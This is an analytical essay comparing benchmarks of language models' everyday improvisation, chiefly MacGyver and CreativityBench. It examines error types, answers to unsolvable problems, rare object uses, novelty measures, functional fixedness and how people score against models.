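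A staple won't go through a lens or most frames, and the duct tape in the stapler answer would have stuck without it. Anyone with scissors could carry out the comforter answer, but the pieces would take up as much room as the whole comforter did, and the owner presumably wanted to sleep under it. GPT-4's answer produces something smaller, which is roughly what the problem required, but doesn't account for why the person wanted the comforter smaller.

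The percentages are shares of all errors, and one answer can contain several errors. If each answer counted at most once per error type, at least 42% of the 200 answers misused a tool, and the true share could be much higher. Because the sample is small, the figure for wrong tool use has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and the gap between unachieved goals and unavailable tools could easily be due to chance.

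The types also overlap. In another MacGyver problem, someone has to get cookies out of a tall jar too narrow for a hand, and the kitchen tongs are slightly shorter than the jar. If a model answered "use the tongs", this could count as wrong tool use because the tongs don't reach the bottom, as a spatial error because they are too short, or as an ignored constraint because the text includes their length.

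Wrong tool use and wrong spatial understanding together make up 53.2% of the errors, and spotting them takes some knowledge of how objects behave. Another 26.4% come from using unavailable tools or ignoring constraints. Tian and colleagues call these hallucinations, and a careful reader could catch most of them just by comparing the answer with the problem.

### Fixes for problems that have none

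In one of the unsolvable problems, someone has a flat tyre and a broken lug wrench, the tool that undoes wheel nuts. The available tools include a stretchy belt, a blunt penknife, duct tape, a hardcover book and a hollow metal pipe so rusty that it breaks under force. Tian and colleagues print one answer that suggests strengthening the pipe with duct tape and using it as a lever. The correct answer is that none of the tools is strong enough.

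The duct tape answer has the same flaw as many infeasible answers to solvable problems. Tape holds things together well, but it won't make a rusty pipe stiff enough to turn a tight nut, and the pipe has nothing to grip the nut with. The only difference from the stapler case is that this problem had no better answer, so the model should have stopped looking for one.

GPT-4 offered a fix for 58.2% of the 377 unsolvable problems. It recognised that the problem was unsolvable and gave the right reason for 38.8%, and gave a wrong reason for another 2.9%. A wrong reason would be, for example, that the tyre can't be changed because the belt is too short.

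Converting the percentages into approximate numbers of problems shows how this affects its answers overall.

| GPT-4's answer | Solvable problems | Unsolvable problems |
|---|---|---|
| A fix that works | 802 | 0 |
| A fix that doesn't work | 490 | 219 |
| "This is unsolvable" | 14 | 157 |

Nearly a third of GPT-4's unworkable fixes (219 of 709) were for problems that had no solution. Its fixes worked about 53% of the time. It was right about 92% of the time when it called a problem unsolvable, but it gave that answer less than half as often as it should have.

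Some of the 219 fixes may be better than this suggests, since that cell would also include any fix that was merely risky or that the raters hadn't thought of.

Tian and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training may be partly responsible. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If people usually prefer a practical suggestion to being told that nothing can be done, the model will learn to make suggestions even when it has no good ones.

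This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. A fair test would compare the same model's answers to the 377 unsolvable problems before and after this training. Some evidence also suggests that the training isn't the whole explanation, since GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 had also learned from human feedback but often made the opposite mistake, calling solvable problems unsolvable.

A lack of permission to call a problem unsolvable doesn't seem to explain these fixes either. When Tian and colleagues later compared several models on 323 of the problems, they told each model to say if a problem was unsolvable and explain why. GPT-4 still seldom identified unsolvable problems correctly.

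### The wrong object or the wrong part

In the more recent CreativityBench, models on average picked the wrong object in 48.5% of tasks and the wrong part of the stored object in another 31.8%. About 60% of the failures were therefore due to not choosing the stored object.

The mix varies a lot between models. The last two columns of the table give a model judge's average grades for physical grounding, from 1 to 5. Physical grounding is how well the proposed use fits the properties of the part the tested model named.

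| Model | Wrong object | Right object, wrong part | Grounding with the wrong object | Grounding with the wrong part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47.9% | 33.9% | 4.39 | 3.37 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 42.8% | 41.9% | 3.45 | 2.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.5% | 18.8% | 4.38 | 4.06 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.5% | 35.3% | 3.50 | 3.31 |
| Llama-3-70B | 44.7% | 33.8% | 2.57 | 2.25 |
| Average of all ten | 48.5% | 31.8% | 3.60 | 3.07 |

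All ten models got lower grounding grades when they chose the right object but the wrong part than when they chose the wrong object. The grounding grade measures whether an answer makes physical sense.

One possible explanation is that a model that picks a different object has often found another method that suits that object. A model that picks the right object, such as a key for slitting tape, may have chosen it by association, because keys are hard and metal and seem useful for opening things. It may then name a part that can't do the job, such as the key's wide, rounded handle.

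This explanation is tentative, because Qian and colleagues don't discuss the comparison and the two sets of answers come from different tasks. But it fits their broader conclusion that models tend to recognise which object might be useful without working out what makes it useful.

Even when a model picks the right part, its fix may fail because the model overlooked a condition the fix depends on. The judge graded how well answers with the right part covered three kinds of condition. Models averaged 3.18 for preparing the part, 3.19 for the surroundings and 2.80 for the object the part acts on. The researchers conclude that models frequently overlook this last kind. For example, an answer might propose cutting tape with a broken lens without considering how thick the tape is.

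The results behind that average differ by company. The seven models from Google, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral did worst on the thing acted on, while the three OpenAI models did worst on preparing the part. This may be partly because the judge used GPT-5.2's solutions for comparison.

### Imagined properties and unsuitable ones

To find out why the failed answers were worse than the stored ones, Qian and colleagues had Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite sort a random 10% of each model's failures, about 11,500 answers in total, into nine categories in four groups. Each answer got one main category and could have several contributing ones.

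In the hypothetical examples below, the task is to open a taped parcel and the stored answer is the tip of a key.

| Group | Category | Example of a losing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physical invalidity | Imagined property | Cut the tape on the serrated edge of a dispenser that has no such edge |
| | Unsuitable property | Slit the tape with the corner of a soft cushion |
| | Not enough capacity | Slit thick tape with a business card, which bends |
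| Impracticality | Destructive method | Smash a picture frame and use the glass |
| | Hard to reach or too complicated | Unscrew a hinge from behind a wardrobe and use its edge |
| Risk or constraint violation | Danger or damage | Burn through the tape with a candle |
| | Broken constraint | Tear the box open when the person needs to reuse it |
| Merely inferior | Workable but worse | Push a ballpoint pen along the seam |
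| | Matter of preference | Use a metal nail file |

Answers failed most often, by far, because they were physically invalid, both as the main reason and as a contributing one. The most common physical problem was that an object's properties didn't suit the task, but imagined properties were also very common. Impracticality and risk or constraint violations were less common but still contributed to a substantial share of the failures. Relatively few answers lost merely because they were inferior.

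How to correct the error depends on whether the model imagined a property or chose an object with an unsuitable one. A model that gives the dispenser a serrated edge has the wrong facts about the object, even though CreativityBench supplies a full description, and could correct the mistake by rereading it. A model that picks the cushion may have the right facts, including that cushions are soft, but it has to infer from them what happens when you press a soft corner against tape.

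It isn't always clear whether a model got an object's material wrong or misjudged that material's properties. If a model proposes prying open a tin with a plastic ruler, it may have treated the ruler as steel, or it may have treated it as plastic but overestimated how stiff plastic is. Both errors lead to the same answer, "pry the lid up with the ruler", so a judge can only tell them apart if the model describes the ruler.

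Some categories also apply to the stored answers. For example, breaking reading glasses to cut something with a lens is about as destructive as smashing a picture frame.

### What persists from 2023

In both analyses, the most common failure is misjudging what an object can do. Tian and colleagues' categories of wrong tool use and wrong spatial understanding match Qian and colleagues' category of physical invalidity fairly closely. The categories of ignored constraints and broken constraints are directly equivalent.

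The other types match less closely. CreativityBench has no separate category for missing the goal. It also has none for unavailable tools, because a model has to name one of the objects it was given, and an invented name counts as wrong. The nearest equivalent is the imagined property, in which the model invents a feature of a real object rather than a whole object. Tian and colleagues' list has no category for workable but inferior answers because they looked only at infeasible ones.

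In Qian and colleagues' pilot on 100 MacGyver problems, answers from GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, to an ordinary prompt averaged 4.22 out of 5 for using only the available tools and using them sensibly, but only 3.44 for both feasibility and physical grounding. This suggests that keeping to the available tools had become easier than judging what they could do. However, the scales may not be equally strict, and the 2023 model GPT-4 was not given the same test.

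The two analyses used different models, tasks and methods, so their agreement is moderately good evidence that physical misjudgement persisted. Their percentages are not directly comparable, because people classified the 2023 errors while a language model classified the later ones, and that model may have misjudged some of the same physical facts as the models it was assessing.

The two classifications also come from different questions. Tian and colleagues started with answers that raters had called infeasible and asked what was wrong with them. Qian and colleagues asked the judge why an answer was worse than the stored one, which assumes that it was worse. Suppose a model proposes opening the parcel with the ballpoint pen. Someone asked whether this would work will probably say yes, but someone asked why the key is better might say that a pen's tip is too blunt for cutting, which sounds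 like physical invalidity.

When GPT-5.2 picked the wrong object, its proposed actions still averaged 4.30 out of 5 for feasibility. A feasible action can fail to open the parcel, so these grades don't strictly contradict the classification, but they make it unlikely that most of those actions were physically impossible. Weaker models supplied many of the 11,500 answers, so the overall pattern may describe them better than it describes GPT-5.2.

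### Missing knowledge or missing checks?

An impossible fix could mean that the model doesn't know enough about the objects, or that it knows enough but doesn't use the knowledge to check its plan. GPT-4's suggestion for separating an egg shows how hard it can be to tell. It proposed lifting the yolk out with chopsticks and added a warning not to break it. So it had apparently identified the main problem with the plan, and it left the solver to deal with it. (The warning could also be a stock phrase from recipes, which would show much less.)

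CreativityBench provides somewhat better evidence that models don't adequately check whether a fix can work. It describes the shape, material and rigidity of every part, but models still often pick parts with unsuitable properties, so simple ignorance of the object can't explain those failures. Qian and colleagues suspect that models match the goal to an abstract function, such as cutting, without sufficiently checking that the object can perform it.

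Even with a full description, the reader has to infer some of the physics. You can't tell from "rigid plastic, 2 mm thick" whether the edge will cut parcel tape. Someone who has opened a lot of parcels can make a good guess, while a model has to work it out from text about similar cases.

Tian and colleagues anticipate the objection that language models fail because they have never handled anything. They reply that the people who solved the same problems also worked purely in their heads. This is only partly convincing, because those people had probably used a stapler many times and could remember what it does to paper and cardboard.

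Both explanations are probably right for some errors. Prompting GPT-4 to check each step reduced its infeasible answers but didn't eliminate them, so it could apparently recognise some of its mistakes but not others. A more direct test would be to ask the model about each impossible step separately, for example whether a staple can go through a glass lens. If it answers no but still proposes stapling the tape to the glasses when solving the whole problem, it had the knowledge but didn't use it.

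## Do models fall back on familiar uses or give up too early?

A model can avoid many impossible fixes by sticking to the usual uses of objects, or by answering that the problem can't be solved. Critics might call either habit "too conventional", a phrase that can also mean giving much the same answer every time. These three habits need separate measurements because a model can have one without the others. For example, GPT-4 hardly ever gave up on a MacGyver problem in 2023, but we can't infer from that whether its ideas were unusual or varied.

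### Calling a solvable problem unsolvable

Tian and colleagues compared models on 323 MacGyver problems in 2023, and raters gave an F to any answer that was wrong about whether the problem could be solved. GPT-3.5 got an F on 37.8% of its answers, Llama2-7b on 30.6%, Claude 2 on 26.7% and GPT-4 on 10.8%. The researchers describe the first three as too conservative, meaning that they treated problems with awkward constraints as unsolvable when a solution existed.

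An F doesn't always mean that the model gave up. Under the rating form, a model gets an F for saying that nobody can roll dough without a rolling pin, but also for offering to change a tyre with a rusty pipe.

The paper doesn't report the two errors separately, but we can put limits on them if we assume that 22.4% of the 323 problems were unsolvable, as in the full dataset. GPT-3.5 correctly explained why 11.4% of the problems had no solution, so it could have wrongly offered a fix for at most 11.0%. It got F grades on 37.8% of the problems, so at least 26.8% must have been solvable problems that it called unsolvable, or about 35% of all the solvable ones. If all its F grades came from this error, the figure would be 49%. The last column of the table gives these limits for all seven models.

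| Model | Wrong about solvability (F) | Correctly explained as unsolvable | Share of solvable problems called unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.8% | 11.4% | 35% to 49% |
| Llama2-7b | 30.6% | 8.5% | 22% to 39% |
| Claude 2 | 26.7% | 16.5% | 27% to 34% |
| Llama2-70b | 17.6% | 5.6% | 1% to 23% |
| Llama2-13b | 13.6% | 2.3% | 0% to 18% |
| PaLM 2 | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0% to 17% |
| GPT-4 | 10.8% | 2.1% | 0% to 14% |

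GPT-3.5, Llama2-7b and Claude 2 often gave up too early. Claude 2 was the best of the seven models at recognising unsolvable problems, but largely because it called so many problems unsolvable. On these figures, it did so for at least 37% of the problems and was right about fewer than half of those.

GPT-4 probably got most of its F grades for proposing fixes to unsolvable problems, not for giving up too early. In its answers to the full dataset, it got solvability wrong 233 times, and 219 of those were fixes for unsolvable problems. If the smaller sample was similar, such fixes account for over 90% of its F grades.

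These limits are approximate, partly because the raters don't seem to have agreed on which problems were solvable. When Tian and colleagues took the best human answer to each problem, raters had accepted a working fix for 88.0% of them. But raters also credited Claude 2 with correctly explaining why 16.5% of the problems had no solution. These add up to 104.5%, so if both figures cover the whole sample, raters counted about 15 problems as solvable when judging one answer and unsolvable when judging another. A rater who hasn't seen a solution can easily accept that none exists, so some of the explanations credited to Claude 2 may have been wrong.

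All seven models are now obsolete, and more recent studies mostly use measures that don't show this error. CreativityBench can't record it, because every task has a stored answer and the model has to name an object. *Automated Creativity Evaluation* grades MacGyver solutions on feasibility, safety and effectiveness, so it presumably counts giving up as an ordinary failure. In the pilot by Qian and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini had to state whether each of 100 MacGyver problems was solvable, but the published results cover only the quality of its answers.

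A good new test would use pairs of problems. One version of the dough problem would include the wine bottle, and the other would replace it with something useless, such as a paper bag. A model that calls everything unsolvable would get only one of the two right, and so would a model that always offers a fix.

### Missing the rarer uses

A familiar use is often the best one available, but choosing it is a mistake when only a rare use will work. CreativityBench can test for this mistake because Qian and colleagues drew its stored answers from every typicality level and from clusters of three sizes (2–4, 5–10 and 10–50 similar affordances).

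Models' scores rose steadily with the size of the cluster that the stored answer came from. Nearly all models also did worse at typicality levels 1 and 2 than at levels 3 to 5. When a model found the right part but the use was rare, the judge gave its answer lower grades for physical grounding, and the model was less likely to mention what someone would have to do to the part first. Qian and colleagues conclude that models remain weak on unusual uses of objects, even when they handle more common repurposing reasonably well.

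The pattern is consistent, but typicality levels measure more than familiarity. GPT-5.2 assigned them under instructions to consider whether the part is hard to reach, whether the use would ruin it, and how well it would work. So level 1 uses are rare partly because they're bad. A model that won't smash a pair of reading glasses to open a parcel loses the point, but that doesn't show it failed to think of the use.

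A low score on rare uses also doesn't show that the model picked a familiar use instead. If the stored answer is the broken lens, a model scores zero whether it proposes breaking a light bulb, which is equally unusual, or softening the tape with a damp sponge, which is a familiar use of a sponge.

The database has a typicality level for every affordance it lists, so researchers could look up how typical the uses that models wrongly chose are. If those uses were clearly more typical than the uses of randomly chosen objects in the same scenes, that would be good evidence that models fall back on familiar uses. Qian and colleagues don't report this comparison, but they show that models do worse on rare uses.

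### Why would a similar distractor help?

Scores also fell as the number of distractors rose from 3 to 12. They fell more steeply between 3 and 9 than between 9 and 12, and Qian and colleagues suggest that extra objects may matter less once the list is long.

A random guesser would show the same curve. With 3, 6, 9 and 12 distractors, it would pick the right object about 25%, 14%, 10% and 8% of the time. Its accuracy would fall 15 percentage points from 3 distractors to 9, but only 2 from 9 to 12, so the flattening needs no special explanation. It would be more interesting to know whether longer lists hurt models more than they hurt a guesser.

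More surprisingly, models scored higher when the distractors were similar to the correct object, and the judge also gave them higher grades for physical grounding and correctness. You'd expect a model to make more mistakes when choosing among several sharp objects than when choosing between a sharp object and some cushions.

Qian and colleagues suggest that similar distractors act as a cue. A model that sees reading glasses listed with a light bulb and a glass picture frame might notice that broken glass could be useful, whereas nothing draws attention to the lens if the other objects are cushions. They found some support for this. Scores fell steadily as the number of dissimilar distractors grew, but with similar ones they fell at first and then partly recovered at nine distractors, perhaps because the extra hints had begun to outweigh the extra choices.

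This is plausible, but the way the tasks were built suggests another explanation. GPT-5.2 compared an object with the stored answer only if it judged that the object could do the job. If it missed a good use for an object, that object could end up among the dissimilar distractors, and a model that chose it for that use would lose the point. A longer list of dissimilar objects would include more of these misclassified ones, which also fits the steady fall.

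The two types of scene may also have had different stored answers. The published settings seem to allow for 1,440 stored answers, each appearing in up to 24 tasks, which would make 34,560 tasks, but the benchmark has only 14,280. Either more than half of the stored answers are missing entirely, or some appear with only certain types of distractor. The second possibility would matter because common uses are easier for models, and it's also easier to find 12 similar objects for a common use than for a rare one.

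Researchers could test the cueing explanation by providing the hint without adding another option. For example, the problem could mention that a neighbour once opened a parcel with a piece of broken bottle that is no longer there. If models then found the lens more often, the hint would explain the improvement; otherwise, the benchmark's labels would be the more likely cause.

### Original wording and varied ideas

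A model could solve a wide range of problems and still lack originality, by repeating what it has read or by giving the same kind of answer each time. Padmakumar and colleagues measured the first of these on 250 MacGyver problems. They used models with searchable training text, so that they could check whether a sequence of words in an answer had appeared there. Their novelty score combines originality o, the share of sequences that are new, with quality q, a model judge's grade rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

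novelty = 2qo / (q + o)

The novelty score is the harmonic mean of originality (o) and quality (q), so it stays low if either is low. For example, "Roll the bottle over the dough until it is flat" contains six sequences of five words. If three of them are new, o is 0.5, and if the judge gives full marks, q is 1. The novelty score is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67. A string of nonsense might have an originality of 1 and a quality of 0.1, which would give an ordinary average of 0.55 but a novelty score of only 0.18.

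The table gives the average results for the OLMo models, using six-word sequences. OLMo-7B-Instruct is OLMo-7B after post-training, in which developers train a model further on example answers and on people's or models' preferences between answers.

| Source of the answers | Quality | Originality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
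| MacGyver's reference solutions | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Novelty rose with both size and post-training, almost entirely because quality rose; originality hardly changed. The two Pythia models, from a different family, show the same pattern. Going from 6.9 to 12 billion parameters raised quality from 0.30 to 0.34 and left originality at about 0.87. So larger models wrote better answers in wording about as new as before, but their ideas weren't necessarily less conventional.

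Padmakumar and colleagues treat the reference solutions as a baseline for average human writing. This is misleading for MacGyver, because GPT-4 wrote many of them and people only checked that they were valid. The gap between OLMo and the baseline is therefore partly due to GPT-4 being a much stronger model.

Counting new sequences also measures wording rather than ideas. "Trundle the merlot across the pastry" is probably a new sentence, but many bakers already know the trick of rolling out dough with a wine bottle. An unusual fix can also be described entirely in common phrases, such as "put it in the bag and shake it".

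*Automated Creativity Evaluation* gets closer to ideas with semantic entropy, which groups ten possible versions of the next step by meaning. Other researchers first developed it for detecting made-up answers. Two versions count as the same idea if each implies the other. Suppose the ten versions for the dough problem are equally likely, and six use the wine bottle, three the water jug and one the cutting board. The entropy is:

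H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

An entropy calculated from the sentences themselves would be 2.30, because it would count every rewording as a new idea.

Semantic entropy stayed about the same, and sometimes fell, as models got larger or newer. This held for Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters, across versions 3, 3.1 and 3.3, and for Vicuna models from 7 to 33 billion. The paper suggests that training may reduce variety by emphasising correct solutions.

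That could be right, but two other explanations seem at least as likely. One is that the measure has little room to rise. If it uses natural logarithms, the models' averages already correspond to about seven to nine equally likely meanings out of ten. The other is that a better model should sometimes have lower entropy, because if only the wine bottle works, it is right to consider nothing else.

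The averages can be high even when a model keeps returning to the same fix, because each version is only the next step of a solution. "Wash the bottle" and "put flour on the board" count as different meanings even if both lead to rolling the dough with the bottle. Counting the different objects and uses in ten complete solutions would be a better test of whether a model repeats itself.

The evidence on post-training is also mixed. Padmakumar and colleagues found it slightly raised originality, but they tested only one pair of models. They cite a 2024 study by Ximing Lu and colleagues that found the opposite using the Creativity Index, and suggest the results may differ because that study searched a large collection of web text instead of the models' own training data. Neither result measures variety between answers, so they don't show whether post-training makes a model's fixes more alike.

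### Is this functional fixedness?

Tian and colleagues describe functional fixedness so broadly that almost any failure to find an unusual use would count, whatever the cause. Duncker's candle experiment supports the narrower idea that people miss a use for the box that they would have found if it weren't holding tacks.

A simpler explanation for the results on rare uses is that language models learn by predicting text, which describes keys opening doors far more often than slitting tape. A model will therefore tend to rate the common use as more probable and will have had fewer chances to learn about the rare one. It would do worse on rare uses even if an object's usual role never interfered. This explanation fits CreativityBench's rarity results well and should probably be the default because it requires few assumptions.

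Some evidence doesn't fit this explanation so neatly. Jones and colleagues found that GPT-3 didn't clearly favour drying your feet with a towel over drying them with a shirt, although towels must be the more common choice in text. CreativityBench also describes the relevant properties of every part, so a model doesn't have to remember that a key has a sharp tip. And if similar distractors act as cues, models must know more than they use, because seeing a light bulb on the list can't give a model new knowledge about lenses. This resembles what happened when Duncker gave participants the box empty.

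Frequency could still explain the cueing result, however. Words about broken glass make other words about cutting more probable, so such hints would help even if the models relied only on word statistics. The result is therefore better evidence that models know about the unfamiliar use than that they show fixedness.

The two explanations may be compatible. The results with five-year-olds suggest that children acquire fixedness by learning what things are for, and repeated exposure to normal uses in text might cause something similar in a model. Qian and colleagues found that people's scores depended less on how common a use was than models' scores did, which suggests that the models' difficulty is not exactly the same as people's. But this evidence is weak, because people solved only 100 tasks and found the stored part so rarely that their scores could not fall much further.

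An experiment to separate the explanations would need to change an object's role while keeping the frequency of its uses the same. The candle problem would be a poor choice because a model could reproduce its famous solution from the training text. Researchers could write new problems of the same kind and first ask the model whether the unusual use would work. They would keep only the problems where it answers yes, then present each one with the object either empty or already in its normal use. With an open model such as OLMo, they could also search the training text to check how common each use is.

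A full container has to be emptied first, which makes the problem slightly harder even for a model that isn't fixed on the container's familiar use. Invented objects would avoid this. Suppose a "dral" is a stiff plastic plate the size of a palm, with one thin, straight edge, and the task is to scrape ice off a windscreen. Half of the prompts would add that people use drals to hold soap, and the other half would add that drals come in several colours. The dral scrapes equally well in both versions, and the training text doesn't associate its name with any use.

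| Comparison | If only the frequency of uses matters | If there is also functional fixedness |
|---|---|---|
| Common use or rare use | Models find the common use more often | The same |
| Empty container or one doing its normal job | Little difference, apart from the extra step | Models miss the unusual use more often when the container is doing its job |
| Invented object without or with a stated purpose | Little difference | Models miss the unusual use more often when they know the purpose |

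CreativityBench's rarity results correspond to the first row, where both explanations predict the same thing. The third row would be the most informative, although mentioning soap might still lead the model to associate the object with soap dishes, which people rarely use on windscreens. Testing many invented objects with different stated purposes would help to address this. If models missed the use even when the stated purpose was closely related to scraping, the association with soap dishes would no longer be a good explanation.

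## Do people solve these problems better than models?

People did slightly better than GPT-4 on MacGyver in 2023, but scored lower than most of the models on CreativityBench. The MacGyver comparison is old. CreativityBench counts an answer as right only if it matches the stored one, so people's low score there doesn't necessarily mean they improvise badly.

### 252 people and GPT-4

Tian and colleagues recruited 252 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant worked on at most five of the 323 problems. For each problem, they decided whether it was solvable, unsolvable or too unclear to tell, then wrote out the steps of a solution or explained why none existed. The raters were in the US and worked through a different website, so it was unlikely that anyone would both solve and grade the problems.

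The paper gives two figures, six and four, for both the average number of human answers per problem and the number of answers from which the best was chosen. Four is almost certainly right, because 252 people doing five problems each would produce at most 1,260 answers, or 3.9 per problem. To match this, the researchers collected about four answers per problem from GPT-4, using four differently worded prompts to reduce repetition.

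Since no participant did the whole set, the score for "one random answer" combines answers from many people.

| Answers counted | Who | Efficient fix | Less efficient fix | Rightly called unsolvable | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random answer | People | 27.6% | 27.6% | 9.9% | 65.1% |
| | GPT-4 | 24.8% | 35.5% | 2.1% | 62.4% |
| Average of all answers | People | 26.2% | 28.7% | 12.9% | 67.8% |
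| | GPT-4 | 24.8% | 33.2% | 5.0% | 63.0% |
| Majority of answers | People | – | – | – | 79.3% |
| | GPT-4 | – | – | – | 73.3% |
| Best answer | People | 72.8% | 15.2% | 10.8% | 98.8% |
| | GPT-4 | 62.5% | 21.1% | 8.7% | 92.3% |

The majority row shows the share of problems on which most answers were correct. People clearly did better than every model except GPT-4, since the next best model, Claude 2, got 52.7% with a single answer.

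The 2.7-point gap between the single answers is too small to mean much. It amounts to about nine problems, and its margin of error is about 7 points if people and GPT-4 succeeded independently. Using the same problems for both could make the comparison more precise, but probably not by enough. A nine-problem lead would be convincing only if people and GPT-4 had different results on no more than about 21 problems, where one succeeded and the other failed. With success rates of 65% and 62%, we'd expect about 150 such problems if the two were independent. The random human answers also scored 2.7 points below the human average, although both figures come from the same pool of answers.

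The 4.8-point gap between the averages is better evidence because it uses about four times as many answers. Its margin of error is about 4 points if all the answers are independent, and about 7 if answers to the same problem always succeed or fail together. So the average participant was probably a little better than GPT-4.

The human lead could be due to grading. It is unclear whether the worse-label rule for solvable problems also applied to people's answers. If it applied only to the models' answers, and as few as 5% of GPT-4's answers had two raters in favour and one against, the human lead would disappear.

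### Who noticed that a problem had no solution?

GPT-4 gave working fixes in 58.0% of its answers, compared with 54.9% for people, but this difference could be due to chance. People did better overall because they correctly recognised an unsolvable problem in 12.9% of their answers, compared with 5.0% for GPT-4, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

This makes the overall ranking depend on how many unsolvable problems the test includes. If 22.4% of the sample was unsolvable, as in the full dataset, the average scores work out as follows:

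- People solved 71% of the solvable problems and recognised 58% of the unsolvable ones.
- GPT-4 solved 75% of the solvable problems and recognised 22% of the unsolvable ones.

At those rates, GPT-4 would have outperformed people on any set where fewer than about 10% of the problems were unsolvable. It's hard to know what share would be realistic. People probably run into plenty of household problems that need a trip to the shop, and noticing this early saves time.

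People probably got some credit by mistake for recognising unsolvable problems. A correct "unsolvable" was the best human answer for 10.8% of problems, but such answers made up 12.9% of all human answers. If every problem counts equally in the average, at least 2.1 points of the 12.9 come from problems where raters also accepted another person's solution, and a problem can't be both solvable and unsolvable. Removing those 2.1 points would reduce the human lead from 4.8 points to 2.7, although some of GPT-4's credit may be wrong in the same way.

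People were wrong about solvability in 16.9% of their answers, about twice as often as GPT-4 (8.7%). With the same assumption about the sample, people called between 10% and 22% of the solvable problems unsolvable, and GPT-4 at most 11%. People were therefore more willing than GPT-4 to call a problem unsolvable, which helped them on some problems and hurt them on others.

Tian and colleagues suggest that functional fixedness may explain why people found slightly fewer working fixes. It may have contributed, but the difference could also be due to chance, haste, or a lack of knowledge about the subject. The study has no condition that would separate these causes.

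### Why four people beat four tries

The human advantage is clearest when comparing the best answers to each problem. At least one participant correctly answered each of the 323 problems except about four, while GPT-4 failed every attempt on about 25. Tian and colleagues describe this human result as a form of collective wisdom.

A simple calculation shows what was different about the two sets of answers. If each answer has a probability p of being correct and four answers are independent, the probability that at least one is correct is:

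1 − (1 − p)⁴

For people, p is 0.678, which gives 98.9%, almost exactly the reported 98.8%. For GPT-4, p is 0.630, which gives 98.1%, but the reported figure is only 92.3%. So GPT-4 tended to fail repeatedly on the same problems, even with a differently worded prompt, whereas when one person failed, the next had a good chance of knowing something the first didn't.

People's answers fit the formula so well that it's a little suspicious. Some problems are harder than others, so even people who have never met should fail together more often than the formula predicts. Inconsistent grading may partly explain the close fit. If raters sometimes accept both "this can't be done" and a fix for the same problem, four people who disagree are very likely to include someone whose answer counts as correct.

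The best-answer score also assumes that someone can pick out the best answer. In a real emergency, four friends with four suggestions would still have to choose one, and the majority score of 79.3% shows that the right answer often lacked broad support. Four different models might also be less likely to all fail on the same problem than four answers from GPT-4, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

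### Complete successes and partial ones

Tian and colleagues plotted the quality of individual answers and found that people tended to either solve a problem perfectly or fail completely, while more of GPT-4's answers fell in between. The average grades show the same pattern.

| Type of answer | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient fix, or rightly called unsolvable | 39.1% | 29.8% |
| Less efficient fix | 28.7% | 33.2% |
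| Partly wrong | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| Mostly or entirely wrong | 10.2% | 15.7% |
| Wrong about solvability | 16.9% | 8.7% |

GPT-4 was more than twice as likely as people to give a partly wrong answer, such as a plan with one impossible step. The researchers think this pattern arises because people who understand a problem and have the relevant knowledge can always find a feasible solution, and often the most efficient one, while GPT-4 draws on a wide range of information but understands it less deeply.

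People's solutions were often flawed. They gave slightly more inefficient fixes than efficient ones, and about 15% of their answers were partly or mostly wrong even though they had correctly judged whether the problem could be solved. Some of the difference in spread is also to be expected when comparing 252 people with a single model, since participants may vary widely in camping experience while all of GPT-4's answers come from the same training.

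### Hotel pizza and aphids

Tian and colleagues converted the grades to scores between 0 and 1, averaged them for each problem and sorted the problems into seven categories to compare results by subject. People did better in familiar categories such as household and personal life, while GPT-4 did better in gardening, farming and fishing. But people did badly on some problems in familiar categories, including demonstrating refraction without a prism (school) and making a sundial (beach).

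The hotel pizza problem, in which a pizza must be heated without the iron touching it directly, is an example of the human advantage. GPT-4's solution was to wrap the pizza in foil and heat it with steam from the kettle, while a participant's was to wrap it in foil and iron it.

Both answers use the foil, but the participant noticed that it also solves the problem with the iron. The rule bans direct contact, so a layer of foil is enough to satisfy it. GPT-4 may have treated the rule as a reason to avoid the iron altogether. Its own method is awkward, because someone has to hold the parcel in the steam and many kettles switch themselves off once the water boils. (Kettles are among the objects that people handled better than GPT-4, and these participants were British.)

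In the gardening example, aphids are attacking some short-stemmed flowers and there is no pesticide. The list has a shallow plastic tray, sprouting garlic cloves, a spray bottle of water, powdered eggshells, silk string and concentrated dish soap. One participant wrote that they didn't know how to repel aphids. Because garlic contains sulphur compounds that work against aphids, GPT-4 proposed soaking crushed garlic in water, straining the mixture and adding the eggshells for the plants' health.

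GPT-4 clearly offered more here than the participant, but its answer isn't obviously the best one. Many gardeners spray aphids with heavily diluted soap, which needs only the soap and the spray bottle, and the eggshells do nothing to help. A rater who doesn't garden might not notice either point. This could affect the whole category, since the raters were also members of the public. When most people know little about a subject, participants will tend to give up and raters will tend to accept a confident answer, and both would make GPT-4 look better than it is.

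Tian and colleagues also averaged scores across the problems that included each object, whether or not the solution used it. People were furthest ahead on problems with a magnifying glass (by 0.60 on the scale from 0 to 1), a rock (0.45) or a calculator (0.41). GPT-4 was furthest ahead on those with a mirror, gardening gloves or a scarf (0.31 each).

These are the largest gaps among what must be hundreds of objects, many of which probably appear in only a few of the 323 problems. Some large gaps would turn up by chance, so these may not reflect people's experience, such as having held a magnifying glass in the sun. The subject differences are more believable because each category contains more problems.

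### Ten annotators on CreativityBench

Before reviewing CreativityBench's stored answers for Qian and colleagues, the ten annotators solved the 100 tasks themselves. They read the task and the descriptions of the objects, then picked the best object and part. The sample was balanced by the number of objects, the similarity of the distractors and the typicality of the stored use.

| | Object score | Part score | Right part, once the object is right |
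|---|---|---|---|
| People | 45.0% | 14.6% | 32% |
| Average of ten models | 51.5% | 19.1% | 37% |
| Best model (Qwen3-32B) | 62.5% | 25.9% | 41% |

People beat only GPT-5 Nano on the part score and only the two Gemini models on the object score. They still did far better than the 14% and 2% expected from guessing.

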